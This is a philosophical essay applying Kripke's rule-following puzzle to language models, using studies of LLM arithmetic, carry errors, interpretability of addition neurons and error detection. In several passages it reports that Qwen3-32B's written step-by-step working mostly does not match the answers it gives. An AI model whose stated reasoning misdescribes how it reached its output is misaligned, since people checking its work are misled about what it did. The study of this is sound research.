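Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to training by putting a model's training data in place of a speaker's past uses of a word. They argue that a high score on new examples doesn't establish that a model has learnt a rule, and that we should also test for abstraction and recursion. Abstraction replaces particular values with variables to form a general function. Recursion applies a procedure repeatedly to its own results, so a short rule can cover inputs of any size.

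One experiment tested abstraction in ten models with publicly available weights, using 214 pairs of word problems. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write a formula for her daily income, (a − b − c)d. It then received its own formula and the quantities from a matching problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is 3,485.

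Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B models did about equally well when they solved the second problem of each pair directly, with 91.6% and 90.2% correct. When they had to apply their own formulas, they got 86.9% and 72.0%, a difference that a test of direct answers alone would not have shown. With quantities of up to 13 digits, the scores for applying the formulas fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Qwen3-32B had written a correct formula for 191 of the problems. It got 181 of these right with the ordinary quantities but only 90 with the large ones, so the drop came mostly from errors in calculation.

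Abstraction can't answer Kripke's sceptic, because the formula contains a minus sign, and the sceptic can ask what makes that sign stand for subtraction. He asked the same question about "count" when the speaker used it to explain "plus". Recursion looks more promising, since it specifies each step.

To test it, Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for adding two numbers column by column. At each step the model had to add the last digits and any carry, put the resulting digit in front of those it already had, and remove the last digit of each number. It had to write out every intermediate state and then the sum. Qwen3-32B gave the correct sum for 90 of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, but only 39 of 100 pairs of 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0%.

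Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums had correct steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it removed the digits properly but wrote 0 as the result of every column, then added an extra step with a carry of 1. This working leads to 100,000, but the model gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all the lengths tested, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched its working. Its carries were right about as often as if it had always written the same digit.

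So the rule as Qwen3-32B wrote it out doesn't explain most of its correct answers. Carroll's Tortoise likewise had every rule in writing and still drew no conclusion. But having the rule made some difference. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 39% right with the rule, 26% when it gave only the sum, and 14% when it worked step by step in its own way. Perhaps copying the remaining digits helped it keep its place.

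Two other experiments tested rules closer to those of logic. In one, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. Its prompt contained a procedure for this, which was to assume that they were and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. The procedure helped with short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. In the other, models answered yes-or-no geometry questions using a criterion from the prompt. OLMo-2-32B was right 57.4% of the time, not much better than guessing, and gave a sound derivation for a correct answer in only 17.6% of cases.

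These results bear most directly on Peacocke's requirement that a thinker take a step because of its form. Qwen3-32B's sums mostly didn't come from the steps it wrote down, so they are no evidence that it took those steps because of their form. Its "+" may still stand for addition, since the sums may have come from some other mechanism. Likewise, a pupil who adds in her head and makes up the working to please her teacher still means addition by "+".

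Barman and colleagues describe their experiments as narrow. They supplied the variables, so the models didn't have to decide what to abstract from. The word problems are a curated sample, and some of the originals may have been in the models' training data. They also say other training methods or the use of tools might extend the range of correct answers. They switched off the mode in which Qwen3 models write out long reasoning before answering. None of the ten models is a frontier model, so we can learn little from the scores about what the strongest systems can do.

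Their use of Kripke is also open to objection. They say his argument should lead us to expect that models won't learn to follow rules from finitely many uses. But people learn from finitely many uses too, and Kripke's speaker gives the right answer to 68 + 57. The sceptic asks what makes it right, and his argument doesn't imply that anyone will make mistakes. A perfect score wouldn't refute him either, because correct answers on any finite set of tests, including tests of abstraction and recursion, fit deviant rules as well as ordinary ones.

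### Slips in long sums

Stronger models have also made mistakes in long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write just the answer. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Accuracy fell well below 100% on longer numbers for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually wrote a short program, and it made mistakes when it failed to run one or miscopied the result.

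Most of the other models' errors were of two kinds. In some, the answer was what misaligning the two numbers would give. In others, the model carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. These two kinds made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The carrying errors fit a small, independent chance of a slip at each column that requires a carry. If that chance is p, the chance of getting through n such columns without a slip is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% chance and 15 columns, that is about 46%. So a model can be right at nearly every step and still get most long sums wrong. This suits Warren's version of dispositionalism, which is based on single steps such as carrying 1. On his account, the model's "+" could stand for addition even if the model hardly ever gave a correct 100-digit sum.

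A person who tried to add two 35-digit numbers in her head would almost certainly make slips like these, and she might make them even on paper, but nobody would conclude that she meant something other than addition. Kripke's objection from error relies on this judgement. If we excuse her, we need a reason not to excuse a model that must answer at once, and low accuracy on long sums isn't enough.

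Qwen3-32B's working on five-digit sums is harder to excuse. It was wrong at most steps and led to a different number from the model's answer. When a person forgets to carry, her answer usually matches her faulty working, and she can often find the slip when she checks. But the researchers didn't give people the same tasks, so this comparison relies on everyday experience of how people add.

Written reasoning helps models greatly, much as paper helps people. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that paired words with numbers between −99 and 99. The models then had to add up the numbers for a series of words, which only required carrying out a procedure they already knew. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up more than about six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude-4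 Sonnet 432, at a success rate of at least 80%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long tasks may come from mistakes in carrying out a plan rather than an inability to reason. As Bie and colleagues point out, models from Google and OpenAI have also won medals in international mathematics competitions. Models' errors in long sums therefore don't show that they can't follow mathematical rules at all.

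When Gemini writes a program containing "A + B", separate software does the adding. One could still say that Gemini means addition by "plus", just as a shopkeeper who uses a calculator does, because Gemini chooses the same operation however long the numbers are. This fits the view that models borrow their norms from speakers. But Kripke's sceptic can ask the same question about the programming language's designers that he asked about a network's developers.

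### How a network adds

Researchers can also look at the mechanism that produces an answer. In 2023 two groups, led by Neel Nanda and Ziqian Zhong, studied small networks trained on modular addition, which works like a clock. With twelve hours, 8 + 6 is 2. According to Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, such networks represent numbers by periodic functions. One can picture each number as an angle on a dial, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. A network can do this with sines and cosines, since

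cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

With twelve hours there are only 144 pairs, so researchers can check them all. Kripke's objection from finitude then has no force, because there are no untested cases on which a deviant rule could differ, but his objection from error remains. If a network gets 143 pairs right and one wrong, it may have made a mistake in modular addition, or it may have correctly computed a slightly different function. Suppose researchers find that the dials give the right result for the pair the network got wrong, and that another part of the network then overrides it. They could call this interference only if they already take the dials to set the standard of correctness.

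Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a full language model, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a twelve-month cycle.

The researchers found this by copying part of the network's internal state from one task to another. When they copied it from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model usually output the total before its conversion to a month, such as 14 for six months after August, and never output a month. They also identified 28 neurons, small units of the network, that do most of the adding and make up about 0.2% of the neurons in their part of the network. Switching off these 28 cut the model's accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part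 left it at 86%. The model uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

Of these results, this one comes closest to meeting Peacocke's requirement about form, because a single mechanism takes the same kind of step whatever the question is about. But it concerns addition, not "and", and it comes from a single model. Feucht and colleagues warn that other models may work differently. The result also doesn't show whether anything in the model amounts to finding the step compelling.

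The 28 neurons raise a version of Kripke's puzzle. They work in groups, and each group computes the sum on a dial with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 positions. On the dial with ten positions, 8 + 6 gives 4, the last digit of 14. All these dials return to their starting position after 100 steps, so together they can't distinguish 14 from 114. When Feucht and colleagues copied states from months into sums, the model sometimes output 114. They suggest the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it processes months, and they suspect they have missed some neurons with longer periods.

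These 28 neurons could be described as adding, or as adding and then subtracting 100 whenever the total reaches 100. Both descriptions fit all totals below 100. It seems natural to say that the neurons add because they help the whole model produce sums, but this describes them by their function. Millikan can describe them this way if training preserved the neurons because they helped produce sums. Peacocke would have to find the answer in the model's present states, and the dials alone aren't enough to determine it.

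Other research suggests that networks add in less orderly ways. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025) that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". As Bie and colleagues describe this finding, one sum activates several independent, flawed mechanisms that together favour the right answer. The dials in Llama-3.1-8B partly fit this description, since each gives only part of the information about a sum. But some heuristics might work only for certain numbers, and in that case a model wouldn't be responding to the form of a sum.

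Two models can also reach the same answers by different methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks can add short numbers using more than one strategy, and that models with similar representations of numbers can still use those representations in fundamentally different ways. Millikan can accept this, because she allows people to use different proximal rules to reach the same truths. If the form of the steps explains the answers in one model but not in the other, Peacocke might have to say that only the first has the concept of addition.

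### Noticing a mistake

Ginsborg's child would be puzzled if someone suggested 43 after 40. The closest thing researchers have tested is whether models detect errors. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models solutions to simple problems, such as one stating that 5 + 8 = 13 and so Jane has 16 apples, and asked whether each solution was valid. The models' average accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99%.

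But the models relied heavily on parts of the network that check whether the numbers in a solution match. These parts can catch the mistake about Jane without doing any arithmetic, because 13 and 16 differ. On its own, this check would pass "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples". The models do compute sums like 5 + 8, but mostly at a later stage of processing than the check. When Bertolazzi and colleagues fed information from the later stage back into the earlier one, the models became much better at detecting errors.

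The child regards 43 as not fitting the numbers before it. These models seem mostly to detect that two numerals differ, not that 16 is the wrong answer to 5 + 8. Larger models may do better, but even good error detection could be just a tendency to output "invalid" after certain solutions, and Ginsborg's parrot could in principle acquire a similar tendency.

Miller objected to Ginsborg that real histories contain mistakes, such as a 15 in a series of even numbers. Sinha and colleagues tested models on such histories by inserting wrong totals into a model's record of its earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made. If a response only has to resemble what came before, making more errors is a good way to go on. A model with the function of predicting text would also be expected to do this, since a text with many errors probably has more to come.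 But for Ginsborg the child should still say 42, so this behaviour counts against treating the model like the child.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning weren't affected, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer to the earlier answers, so the models seem to have ignored those answers rather than sensed that they didn't fit.

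A model's account of how it reached an answer is also unreliable. Most of the steps Qwen3-32B presented for its sums didn't lead to them. If it wrote that 42 comes next because each number is two more than the last, that might have little to do with why it output 42. People also misdescribe their own reasoning, and Ginsborg doesn't require the child to explain herself. But Ginsborg does believe the child who says that 42 fits, and it is harder to believe a model that so often misdescribes how it reached its answers.

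A conflict inside the network would be better evidence. When Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong month for questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?", Feucht and colleagues found that it had often computed the right total, here 30, and then failed to convert it to the right month. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) looks for such conflicts in three-digit sums. It uses probes, small programs trained to read a network's internal states, to detect both the answer the model is about to give and the correct one. If the two answers differed, researchers would know that the model was about to make a mistake. But the model itself would have to respond to the difference to have anything like the child's sense of fit.
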